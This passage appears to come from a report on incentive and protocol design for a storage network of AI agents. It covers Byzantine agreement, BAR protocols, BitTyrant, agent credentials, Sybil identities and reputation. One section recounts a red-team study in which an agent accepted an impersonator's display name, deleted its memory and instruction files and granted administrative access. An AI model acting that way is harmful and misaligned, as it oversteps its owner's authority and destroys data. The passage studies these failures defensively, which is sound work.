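The second rule will sometimes punish honest agents. Suppose the fine is 2, which is more than the 1 an agent saves by refusing, and accidents cause an honest agent to miss 1% of rounds. It would lose an average of 0.02 per round to fines, compared with the 2 it gains when both partners store. But if the penalty were expulsion, the rule would remove an honest agent after about 100 rounds on average. The network can therefore apply small fines automatically, but it needs someone to consider the circumstances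 before it expels an agent.

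## Turning the game into a distributed protocol

In a game defined by a payoff table, A and B move at the same time, both see what happened, and each receives the stated payoff. On a network of 100 machines with different owners, software has to make all three happen, and it has to run on the machines of the agents it is supposed to constrain.

| The game model assumes | On a real network | What to build |
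|---|---|---|
| Players move simultaneously | One message always arrives first | Commitments that hide each choice until everyone has chosen |
| Everyone sees the same history | A machine can tell different partners different things | An agreement protocol |
| A referee knows who broke the rules | Often only the two agents involved know | A witness made up of the agents themselves |
| Payoffs arrive as stated | Owners control their own disks and money | Penalties that other agents can impose, such as refusing service |
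| Nobody knows which round is the last | A file has a last piece and an exchange has a last message | A random end, or a last step too small to matter |

### Agreeing on what happened

Suppose agent A checks whether a file is still on agent D's disk and reports the result to B and C. B and C need to record the same result. Otherwise, B may punish D by refusing to cooperate while C does not, and C may then treat B's refusal as a defection.

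Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this as a commanding general sending an order to lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

With three participants and unsigned messages, a single traitor makes agreement impossible to guarantee. Suppose A tells B that the file is there, and C tells B that A reported it missing. If C is lying, B must go by what A said. But B would receive the same messages if A had told B and C different things, so B must go by A's word in that case too. By the same reasoning, C must go by what A told C. If A lies, B and C can therefore end up with different records even though both are honest.

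Four participants can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. A sends its report to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it heard to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three reports it holds. If D lies, B and C still have two true reports against one false one. If A lies, B, C and D all hold the same three reports and reach the same result.

In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 participants, so more than two thirds must be loyal. A network of 100 can tolerate 33. The original method needs more rounds of relaying for each additional traitor, and the number of messages grows from 9 for four participants and one traitor to about 10⁶⁵ for 100 participants and 33 traitors. Later protocols use far fewer messages.

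Signatures change the result. If A signs "present" for B and "missing" for C, the two can exchange the signed messages. Both then have proof that A lied and can apply the same fallback rule, such as ignoring the report. Lamport and colleagues showed that when every participant signs and forwards what it receives, the loyal ones reach agreement however many traitors there are.

This result assumes that participants can detect a missing message. On the internet, a slow machine and a silent one look the same for a while. A protocol that must stay correct however late messages arrive needs more than two thirds of its participants to be reliable, even with signatures. This is why the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues, which uses signatures, tolerates unreliable participants only if they make up slightly fewer than a third of the total.

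Agreement also doesn't make a report true. If A falsely tells everyone that the file is missing, all the honest agents will record the same falsehood.

The larger gap is that the method gives selfish agents no reason to take part. It assumes that loyal generals will relay messages, but relaying uses a selfish agent's bandwidth and mostly benefits others, so an agreement protocol is a public good, much like the shared index. Selfish agents may also care which result the group adopts. Vilaça therefore studies a version in which each agent's proposal must have an equal chance of being chosen, and agents can crash but do not otherwise fail.

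### Making every message worth sending

Aiyer and colleagues built their backup service in three layers. The lowest is a replicated state machine, in which every computer keeps a copy of the records and applies the same commands in the same order, so the group behaves like one reliable computer.

They suggest groups of 10 to 30 machines, because larger ones become impractical. The storage network could form four groups of 25, each able to tolerate 7 Byzantine machines. Splitting makes the network more fragile, because 8 faulty machines in one group could break it, whereas an undivided network of 100 could tolerate 32.

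In older designs, a leader proposes commands on behalf of other machines, which a selfish leader has no reason to do. Here, the machines take turns proposing their own commands. If the proposer is too slow, the group records an empty entry, and no other machine can use that turn to propose. The proposer doesn't help to finish its own turn, because it could gain by stalling until the group accepted its command. Because the proposer is excluded, the system needs 3f + 2 machines to tolerate f Byzantine ones, one more than the usual minimum.

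The designers then looked for ways in which a selfish machine could save effort, and removed the gain from each:

- **Staying silent.** Each machine sends a partner nothing further until the message it expects from that partner arrives. In a group of 25, a proposer needs replies from 17 of the other 24. If it has skipped a message to one partner, that partner will ignore it. If the 7 Byzantine machines ignore it too, only 16 are left and it can't get anything recorded.
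- **Sending a cheaper message.** A machine could falsely say that it never received a proposal, to avoid sending the proposal on. The "nothing received" message is as long as the longest possible proposal, so the lie saves no bandwidth.
- **Using delays.** A machine whose timeout messages arrive much too early or too late has to send an extra message, called a penance, to every machine except the one that reported it. The reporter is exempt so that reporting creates no extra work for it.
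- **Disappearing.** A machine that has waited a week for a reply lists the silent partner as faulty. Once 8 machines in a group of 25 have listed the same partner, the rest cut it off too. At most 7 are Byzantine, so at least one of the accusers is not.

In the middle layer, the group settles disputes about unanswered requests. A can place its request in the shared record, and B has a copy of that record. If B does not answer in time, 8 machines sign a statement saying so.

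Sending entire backups through the record would be very slow, so A normally records only a summary of its request and sends the data directly to B. If B ignores the request, A sends all of it through the record, which makes more work for B than a direct answer would have. This threat is credible because A can't reuse that place in the record until it has either B's reply or the full request to put there. A selfish B therefore answers directly, so the slow route is rarely necessary.

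The top layer defines what counts as a valid answer, so no one has to judge whether an excuse is honest. When A asks for its file, B can return it, show that the 30-day storage period has expired, or show that A has since replaced the file. (A machine recovering from a crash also gets a grace period.) Any other signed answer proves misconduct, and the group evicts B. If B refuses to store a file because its disk is full, it must produce signed storage requests from other agents that add up to its quota.

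The prototype backed up 100 MB to 10 machines in under four minutes, and the data would have survived the loss of any three of them. With 23 machines, recording a command took about 175 milliseconds, which is slow for a database but fast enough for backups.

Aiyer and colleagues prove that following the state machine protocol is a Nash equilibrium by checking, for each message, whether a machine could gain by omitting it, changing it, sending it at the wrong time or sending extra messages. The proof assumes that the service is worth far more to participants than the work it requires, that they prepare for the worst the Byzantine machines could do, and that rational participants do not collude; any that do count towards the limit of 7 Byzantine machines.

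It also assumes that rational participants will follow an equilibrium once they have one. Language models are less dependable, as the games of Huynh and colleagues showed. But an agent running the default software only has to leave it unchanged, without working out the equilibrium, and the agent's owner has no reason to interfere if the protocol has no profitable deviations. Agents that deviate by mistake would count toward the number of Byzantine faults the protocol can tolerate.

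### Fair exchange in BAR Gossip

A replicated state machine is too slow for live video. Li, Clement and colleagues (2006), in *BAR Gossip*, designed a lighter protocol in which a broadcaster sends each fragment of a stream to a few viewers, who pass it on. In a conventional gossip protocol, each machine picks random partners and swaps whatever the other lacks. A selfish viewer could contact many partners, collect fragments from all of them and send nothing. BAR Gossip limits this by dividing each exchange into four steps:

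1. **Choosing a partner.** The viewer signs the round number and uses the signature as the seed for a random number generator, which picks the partner. Nobody else can predict the choice, but the partner can verify it and rejects anyone who has come to it out of turn.
2. **Comparing lists.** The viewer sends a hash of the list of fragments it holds. The partner replies with its own list, and the viewer then reveals the list behind the hash. Neither can adapt its list to the other's.
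3. **Sending locked data.** Each side sends the same number of fragments in encrypted form, with a signed description of the contents.
4. **Swapping keys.** Each side sends the key that unlocks its fragments.

A viewer that claimed to have a fragment it lacks would have to send something false under its own signature, which is grounds for eviction. Hiding a fragment only reduces what the viewer can get in return. It saves no bandwidth, because the lists have a fixed length.

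The last step is the hardest, because a viewer that has received its partner's key no longer needs the partner. No deterministic procedure can guarantee a fair swap without a trusted third party, so Li and colleagues settle for a swap that is fair enough. A viewer that has not received the key keeps asking for it, up to a fixed number of times. Receiving these requests uses the partner's bandwidth, so the partner saves bandwidth by sending the key.

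Under strict one-for-one trading, viewers who have missed fragments and have little to offer fall behind. A second kind of exchange lets them send junk data in place of some real fragments. In the prototype, a junk fragment was 39% larger than a real one, which gave viewers a reason to send real fragments when they had them. A viewer that did so used about 300 kilobits per second of upload bandwidth, compared with 317 for one that sent as much junk as possible.

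Viewers who followed the protocol received more than 93% of fragments on time when up to 20% of participants were Byzantine, or when up to 40% colluded. With conventional gossip, an honest viewer whose peers were all selfish received only what the broadcaster sent it directly.

Li and colleagues proved that one-for-one trading is an equilibrium for viewers who consider each exchange separately. They tested the catch-up exchanges against five alternative strategies but did not prove an equilibrium for them. The protocol also relies on the broadcaster, who holds every viewer's private key and appoints an auditor to check suspicious data. The storage network has no participant that all the others would trust with their keys.

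### A game authority

The previous two systems each protect one particular service. Dolev, Schiller and colleagues (2011), in *Robust and scalable middleware for selfish-computer systems*, proposed a general layer of software, called a game authority, that would enforce the rules of any game in which the players know each other's options and payoffs. It has a legislative service for choosing the rules, a judicial service for auditing moves and an executive service for carrying out moves and punishments. Each round works as follows:

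1. The agents agree on the outcome of the previous round.
2. Each agent chooses a move and publishes a commitment to it, for example a hash of the move combined with a random number. The agents agree on the full set of commitments.
3. All agents reveal their moves, and everyone can check them against the commitments.
4. The agents audit the moves and agree on who broke the rules.
5. The executive service carries out the moves and punishes the offenders.

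The commitments make the moves effectively simultaneous. In the two-agent storage game, the order of moves hardly matters because refusing is dominant. It would matter if two agents were bidding for the last free space on a disk, since the later bidder could bid slightly more. The random number stops others from hashing every plausible bid to find a match. An agent could still refuse to reveal its bid after seeing the others, so doing so has to count as an offence.

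Dolev and colleagues count a move as an offence if it is not the agent's best response to what the others did in the previous round. An earlier report on the design, *Game Authority for Robust Distributed Selfish-Computer Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2006), accordingly treats agents that are not selfish as Byzantine and excludes them. In the basic storage game, the authority would therefore punish agents for storing. For it to punish those who refuse to store instead, the designer would first have to make storing the best response, for example with a side-payment contract.

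The design requires more than two thirds of the machines to run the authority's software honestly, or a majority if messages carry signatures. It also assumes that the executive service is trustworthy. Dolev and colleagues argue that treating every layer of software as selfish makes a system too complicated to predict. But an owner who would rewrite an agent to save disk space could also rewrite the part that audits others. Aiyer and colleagues avoid this problem by making it in each machine's interest to send every message the protocol requires, though only for one fixed protocol. Hardware attestation might reduce the problem by certifying that a machine runs the standard auditing software.

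Auditing is harder when agents act in groups. A coordinator might have one agent break the rules while a second pretends to join the punishment but secretly helps the offender. Dolev and colleagues describe a strategy that deters such groups up to a chosen size, but the memory it needs grows at least as fast as the number of possible groups. One hundred agents can form 161,700 groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

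### The last message

Commitments and audits don't remove the incentive to keep quiet at the end. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies this problem in secret sharing, which splits a secret, such as the key to an encrypted archive, into shares that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

Suppose three agents each hold one share of a secret and need all three shares to reconstruct it. Each wants to learn the secret but prefers to be the only one who does. An agent can't learn anything by sending its share, and might help the others learn the secret. Withholding the share is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so nobody sends. Repeating the attempt a known number of times doesn't help, for the same reason that a known last round undermines cooperation in repeated games.

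Halpern and Teague solved this by making the end random. In their protocol, the agents toss coins so that an agent due to send its share can't tell whether the others are about to send theirs. If an agent fails to send a share when it should, the others stop for good.

The effect is easiest to calculate in a simplified version. In each round, the agents receive new signed shares, which contain the real secret with probability β and a recognisable dummy otherwise. They can tell which only after combining the shares. Suppose learning the secret together is worth 2 to each agent, learning it alone is worth 3, and not learning it is worth 0. An agent that withholds its share gets 3 if the round was real. If it was a dummy, the others stop and the agent gets nothing. Withholding is therefore worth 3β on average, compared with 2 for continuing to send, so sending is better if β is below 2/3.

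With β at 0.5, withholding is worth 1.5 and the agents need two rounds on average. They need more rounds when learning the secret alone is worth more. If it were worth 20, β would have to be below 0.1, and the agents would need more than ten rounds on average.

BAR Gossip has a weakness by the same reasoning. Li and colleagues assume that the broadcast is endless or ends unpredictably, so viewers always have something to lose by being evicted. They leave open what happens when viewers know that a broadcast is about to finish. Viewers then have almost nothing to lose by being evicted, and only the repeated key requests still give them a reason to cooperate.

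### BitTorrent and its strategic client

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, went into wide use with a much looser form of reciprocity. Its creator, Cohen, explained in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003) that the system cuts a file into pieces of about a quarter of a megabyte, and people downloading the same file send each other the pieces they lack. The receiver can detect false data by checking each piece against its published hash.

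Each machine uploads to four others by default. Every ten seconds, it picks those that have recently sent it data fastest. Under this rule alone, newcomers would be shut out and machines would never discover better partners, so each machine also makes one trial upload to a peer regardless of what that peer has sent. It switches the trial to a different peer every 30 seconds. Cohen compares the trial upload to tit for tat's opening cooperation. Machines also download the rarest pieces first, so they usually have something that others want.

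The rule resembles tit for tat, but a machine only has to be among its partner's fastest sources. It can return less than it receives. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) argues that an auction is the more accurate model. In an auction, a bidder does best to offer just enough to win, and ordinary BitTorrent software often offered much more than that.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, collected data from about 300,000 internet addresses and modelled how likely a BitTorrent peer was to return an upload. A machine sending 100 kilobytes per second to a peer could cut its rate to 15 and reduce its chance of getting data back by only about one percentage point. Cutting the rate to 10 would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

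They then wrote BitTyrant, a program that exploits this without changing the BitTorrent protocol. For each peer, it estimates how much it must upload to get data back and how much it will receive. It first serves the peers that return the most data for each unit uploaded, then works down the list until it runs out of upload capacity. BitTyrant sends 10% less to a peer that has reciprocated for three rounds and 20% more to one that stops reciprocating.

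Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and a standard program side by side on 114 real downloads, with the same limit on upload speed. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast at the median, and at least twice as fast in a quarter of cases.

In a test network of 350 machines, average performance improved when every machine used BitTyrant and still uploaded at full capacity. Performance got worse when fast machines stopped uploading once doing so no longer sped up their own downloads. A slow machine's average download time for a file rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even a machine with an upload capacity of 100 kilobytes per second needed 190 seconds instead of 108.

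Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people used the default software and didn't try to cheat. Reciprocity discouraged outright free riding, but much of the speed came from fast machines that uploaded more than they had to. A network of AI agents probably can't rely as much on owners keeping the default software. Writing BitTyrant took a research team and a large measurement study, but an owner can now ask a coding agent to look for similar ways to contribute less.

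One of their remedies was to count data instead of comparing speeds. When two BitTyrant programs recognised each other, they switched to trading block for block and gradually increased the rate. This caps how much either side can take without giving.

### Exchanging backups in 1,000 pieces

The same idea can be applied to the storage network. If A stores B's whole backup before B has stored anything, B can leave without storing A's, which gives A −1 and B 3. Suppose instead that each backup is split into 1,000 equal pieces, and A and B take turns storing one of each other's pieces, starting with A. Storing a piece lowers an agent's payoff by 0.001, and having one stored raises it by 0.003.

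If B suddenly stops after A has stored its kth piece, B has stored k − 1 pieces for A. A's result is

0.003(k − 1) − 0.001k = 0.002(k − 1) − 0.001

Each completed pair of pieces leaves A with a gain, so its worst result is −0.001, which happens if B stops before storing anything. A is never more than one piece behind. This limit doesn't depend on B's motives, so it also protects A if B crashes or behaves irrationally.

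B has little reason to stop early. Stopping at the first piece would save B 0.001 but lose it the 1.998 it would gain from the other 999 exchanges. B gains by stopping only at the last piece. But if both agents know that nothing will follow, in theory cooperation fails from the first piece, as in any game with a known end. Lasting pairs avoid this because the next backup gives B a reason to complete the current one.

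Smaller pieces reduce the possible loss but take longer. If each pair of pieces adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, 1,000 pairs add less than two minutes and 100,000 add almost three hours. BitTorrent avoids such delays by keeping about five requests open at a time. If A did the same, it could end up five pieces behind instead of one and lose 0.005.

A can also delete B's unreciprocated piece and get the disk space back. But when A and B separate and return each other's files, A can't take back data that B has already received. Alternating still limits the difference to one piece, but the last piece may be worth far more than 0.001 if an archive won't open without it. Erasure coding solves this by adding redundant pieces, so the owner can rebuild the file even if some are missing. Aiyer and colleagues use it to spread each backup over several machines. In a group of ten, an agent contributes 1.3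 GB of disk space for each gigabyte it backs up and can recover everything after losing two partners.

Even if A and B take turns sending pieces of their data, B can complete the exchange and delete A's data the next day. A therefore still needs to check that B has the data after the exchange, and needs a way to make a failed check count against B. If A's complaint requires signatures from 8 machines in a group of 25, it also matters that the 8 keys belong to 8 different owners.

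## Establishing who the participants are

In the storage network's groups of 25, complaints signed with eight different keys are enough to cut an agent off. But anyone can generate a key in a fraction of a second, so one owner with eight keys could expel any agent. A protocol therefore needs some way to connect keys to owners before it counts votes, keeps records or punishes defectors.

### What a credential proves

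A credential can show that an agent controls a key, which the agent demonstrates by signing a new random number from its partner. A credential can also show that the agent has its owner's permission. For example, the owner might sign a statement that the agent with a certain key may offer 50 GB of the owner's disk until the end of the year.

If the agent hands part of its job to another agent, it can in turn sign a narrower permission for that agent. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account, handles one such step well. However, no deployed standard lets a partner verify a chain of several steps.

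Neither kind of credential shows how an agent will behave. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. They propose recording an agent's normal behavior and checking for departures from it. This could catch a crude swap, but it might also flag an honest owner's routine model update.

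Credentials usually don't show that an agent can do what it claims, either. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis in which a malicious agent exaggerated its abilities in its public description and won most of the available tasks. It passed authentication because it was the agent it claimed to be. *AgentDID* adds a challenge at the time of the interaction that requires the agent to give evidence of its current state, such as its workload.

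Credentials also don't show whether the participants are independent. Eight valid keys could belong to eight strangers, to one owner, or to eight owners whose agents all run the same model and will make the same mistake.

### An agent that accepted a name as proof

A credential is useful only if the agent checks it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and lasting memory, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to match an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the underlying account was not the owner's and refused to cooperate.

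The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

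Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. That would help on one chat service, but the number wouldn't identify the owner on another. A more reliable solution is for conventional software to check a signature before a command reaches the language model, because a persuasive message can't change the result of that check.

### Agent credentials in late 2026

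A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced, lets agents find and message each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, skills and security requirements. Two of the protocol's maintainers presented version 1.0 as the first stable release at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026). The version's new features include signed cards.

A signature helps a client check who published a card and whether anyone has altered it. But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists signatures as optional, and each operator still has to decide which signers to trust. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes an unsigned card as merely a suggestion.

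MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools and data. Its largest revision so far came out on July 28, 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, every request now includes the client program's identity. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* adds that clients now identify themselves through a published document instead of registering automatically with each server, and can check which authority issued a permission. These changes strengthen the connection between client and server, but Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that the specification still does not cover the agent's own identity, the delegation of authority or the keeping of audit records.

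Official standards are at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute NIST asked basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether its identity should be fixed or change with each task. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 responses and was planning a demonstration project. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses but still lists the project as soliciting comments.

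In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only SPIFFE, together with related work called WIMSE, as ready for production. It gives running programs short-lived credentials that identify them but don't specify what they may do. The designer of the storage network can therefore use existing tools to check keys and simple permissions, but must separately decide how many keys each owner may have.

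### Many identities, one owner

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one participant controls and presents as independent. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority to limit identities, a participant can always create Sybil identities under realistic conditions.

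Sybil identities undermine any rule that counts participants. The storage network's agreement protocol works only if fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. If a cheat adds 50 identities to a network of 100 honest agents, the protocol can tolerate at most 49 Byzantine machines out of the 150 it counts, so the cheat can break it without corrupting anyone else's machine.

They can also inflate reputations. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) names EigenTrust as a classic system for combining agents' ratings of their partners into one score for the whole network. Researchers at Stanford designed it for file sharing in 2003. Each agent divides its trust among its partners according to how well they have treated it, and ratings from highly rated agents carry more weight. Agent i's score is

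tᵢ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ

Here cⱼᵢ is the share of agent j's trust that goes to i. The designer chooses a few trusted agents in advance and gives them a fixed share, a, of all trust, and pᵢ is i's portion of that share. A computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

Suppose a is 0.2, the scores add up to 1, and honest agents give a fraction f = 0.01 of their trust to a cheat's identities. If those identities trust only each other, their combined score is

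(1 − a)f / [a + (1 − a)f] = 0.008 / 0.208 ≈ 3.8%

The number of fake identities does not appear in this formula, so creating a thousand more would not raise the total. The trusted agents are essential, because if a were 0, the cheat's identities would eventually absorb all the trust in the network. Fake identities still help a little. A cheat with one agent that rates others normally would score about 0.8%, but it could raise that agent's score to 2.1% by adding one fake partner and having the two rate only each other.

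Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that this weakness is unavoidable in a large class of reputation systems, which they called symmetric, whose scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. A system is Sybil-proof if no owner can gain by adding fake identities, and no useful symmetric system is Sybil-proof. A cheat can build a fake copy of the whole network, and a symmetric system has to give the copy of the best-rated agent the same score as the original because the pattern of ratings around both is the same.

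The solution is to rate agents from a particular starting point. Suppose A trusts C with up to five files, and C trusts D with up to two. If nobody else vouches for D, A can trust D with at most two files, and no number of fake identities behind D can increase that limit. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this idea to payments between agents.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings of this kind on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. Each buyer's rating of a provider depends on links through the buyer's existing network of payments. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker an amount equal to 20% of the buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. The drawbacks are that there is no single score everyone can rely on and that a buyer with no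 history has no starting point.

### A reputation registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. One registry gives agents identities, and another records feedback from their clients. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in these two registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until May 13. They also downloaded the files describing the agents and recorded what each transaction cost. To find Sybil identities, they traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source.

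| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

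Most registrations were therefore placeholders. The share of working agents may be even lower than the table suggests, because an agent can declare a service that isn't running.

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers have the same owner, because a company could fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels. This looks more like automated rating than reviews by independent customers.

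Faking a reputation was cheap. On each blockchain, one more top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. On Base, this cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. Lowering a score was just as easy, because the registry accepted ratings far outside the normal scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average from 99.9 to zero.

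The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend this average to serve as a trust score. They warn that unfiltered ratings are vulnerable to Sybil identities, and expect other services to select reviewers and calculate scores. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems this requires did not yet exist. They recommend six changes:

- Separate working agents from reserved names, and hide the latter from searches.
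- Give each type of rating a fixed scale.
- Use medians or similar averages, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
- Require evidence of a real payment or task, which at least 98.7% of ratings lacked on every blockchain.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises.
- Limit influence per owner instead of per account, for example by grouping accounts with a common source of funds.

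The last change matters most, because without it the others are easy to get around. A median resists manipulation only if fewer than half of the ratings are fake, and flagged reviewers supplied more than 90% of the feedback on two of the blockchains. Evidence of payment is weak on its own, since an owner can buy from its own agent and get the money back, apart from fees. Grouping by source of funds would stop careless cheaters, but careful ones could fund each account separately.

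### Starting again under a new name

An owner can also use identities one after another, abandoning each when its record goes bad. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the common term whitewashing for this. If new identities are easy to create, a cheat never has to keep a reputation worse than a newcomer's, so the network can punish cheats only by treating all newcomers badly.

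Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They studied a large population whose members meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. They proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation.

The storage game shows how large these dues must be. Suppose the network takes m rounds to exclude an agent that refuses to store. The cheat gets 3 per round during that time instead of the honest agent's 2, so it gains m in total. It then returns under a new name and has to store for others for k rounds before anyone stores for it. It gets −1 per round during this probation instead of 2, which is a loss of 3k. Replacing its identity therefore stops paying once 3k is at least m, or

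k ≥ m / 3

If exclusion takes 12 rounds, probation must last at least four. Over four rounds of probation, an honest newcomer gets −4 instead of 8, a loss of 12. Its established partners gain 4 in total because they receive storage without giving any, so the network as a whole loses 8. The newcomer breaks even only after six rounds, so an owner who needs a backup for less time has no reason to join.

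The calculation gives every round equal weight. If another round follows with probability δ = 0.99, the cheat gives slightly less weight to the later probation, which then has to last five rounds. If δ is 0.9, no probation is long enough, because cheating for 12 rounds and then leaving for good is worth about 21.5, compared with 20 for storing honestly. Detecting cheats sooner is the only solution in that case, and it also allows a shorter probation when δ is high.

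The problem is more serious if an owner can run several identities at once, because it can put a second identity through probation while the first is still cheating. Storing for others during probation lowers the owner's payoff by 1 per round, but the owner gives up nothing else, because its own files are still safe under the first identity. Over 12 rounds, the owner gets 36 − 4 = 32, compared with 24 for storing honestly. To remove this advantage, probation would have to last 12 rounds, and each honest newcomer would lose 36. Partners would also have to check newcomers frequently, since an agent could otherwise pretend to store during probation.

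The designer can't leave this policy to the language models. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested favoured partners with no history over partners that had recently cooperated, so an agent would benefit from discarding even a good record.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

A good reputation normally discourages cheating because the agent would lose future business. But it also brings in more money or data that the agent could steal. *Tempting the Agent* models both effects. The agent earns a fee f on each unit of business and could steal a share θ of it, and β is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit to lose, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

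θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the total value of all present and future fees from one unit of business per period. If the fee is 1% and β is 0.95, this total is 20%. An agent that could steal 30% of the money it handles would become more tempted as its reputation improved, while one that could steal only 10% would become less tempted. High ratings alone therefore don't justify entrusting an agent with much larger sums than before.

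Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation can discipline language-model agents, and they identify three ways an operator can separate an agent's record from its behaviour. The operator can change the model, prompt or tools behind an established name, replace a discredited agent with a new one, or copy a trusted agent and modify the copy. An agent can also build up a good record in hours by completing many small transactions, then exploit it in one large transaction. Hu and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict and monitor what agents do instead of rating them afterwards.

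A record attached to the owner rather than to the agent's name survives all three manoeuvres. If an owner changes the model, the network can keep the owner's record and check the new version closely until it has a record of its own. Resetting the record after every update would punish owners for installing security fixes. A modified copy can start as a newcomer, even if it closely resembles the original.

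Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make Sybil identities unprofitable, but they consider this a form of economic regulation that leaves reputation's other weaknesses in place. Their objection remains serious in open markets, where an agent may have no identifiable owner.

### Fees, bonds, probation and verified owners

An entry fee makes each new identity expensive. A bond is a deposit that an agent loses if the network finds that it has defected. An entry fee, a bond, or a check that each owner is a different person could replace probation in the storage network. The table assumes that an agent gains 12 by cheating with one identity before being excluded.

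| Method | Cost to a cheat of each replacement | Cost to an honest newcomer | Who may stay out | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of 12 | 12 | 12 | Owners with little money | Payment may reveal the owner |
| Bond of 12 | 12 | Use of the money while it is locked up, and the risk of losing it by mistake | Owners with little spare money | Payment may reveal the owner |
| Probation of 4 rounds | 12, or 4 if served in advance | 12 | Owners who need storage only briefly | None |
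| Verified owner | Finding another person to register | Time and paperwork | People without accepted documents | The verifier learns who the owner is |

Fees and bonds work even if an owner prepares several identities in advance, because the owner has to pay for each one. A fee is less wasteful than probation, since the network can divide the money among its members, whereas storage lost during probation benefits nobody. A bond costs honest agents least if mistakes are rare.

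Verification deals with Sybil identities most directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and linking each of their agents to it, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. The network can then count those agents' endorsements as one. This doesn't stop an owner from paying friends to register, and it relies on a trusted credential issuer.

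Visible links between agents also let others follow an owner's activities. Even without such links, an agent that presents the same card everywhere is easy to track. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes this risk and proposes cards that reveal only selected details.

Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to combine verification with privacy. An authority checks each owner and issues them one permanent pseudonym for each network, using encryption that prevents even the authority from linking the pseudonym to the owner. Owners then can't escape a bad record within a network, but nobody can connect their activities across networks. But an owner whom a network expels by mistake can't start again, so the network needs an appeals process.

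The storage network can use different methods for different activities. A bond is enough protection when two agents exchange backups, because the possible gain from cheating is small and known, but it is not enough for votes on evictions. An owner could post eight bonds of 12, gain control over who stays in a group of 25, and get all 96 back if nobody noticed. The network can let unverified agents store files after posting a bond, but give votes only to verified owners, with one vote per owner however many agents they run.

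## Monitoring conduct and penalising defection

Once the storage network can trace each agent to an owner, it can keep penalising that owner even if they change names. It still has to find out who has defected. A can check whether B still has A's backup by asking for a random piece of it and comparing the piece's hash with the one A recorded when it sent the file.

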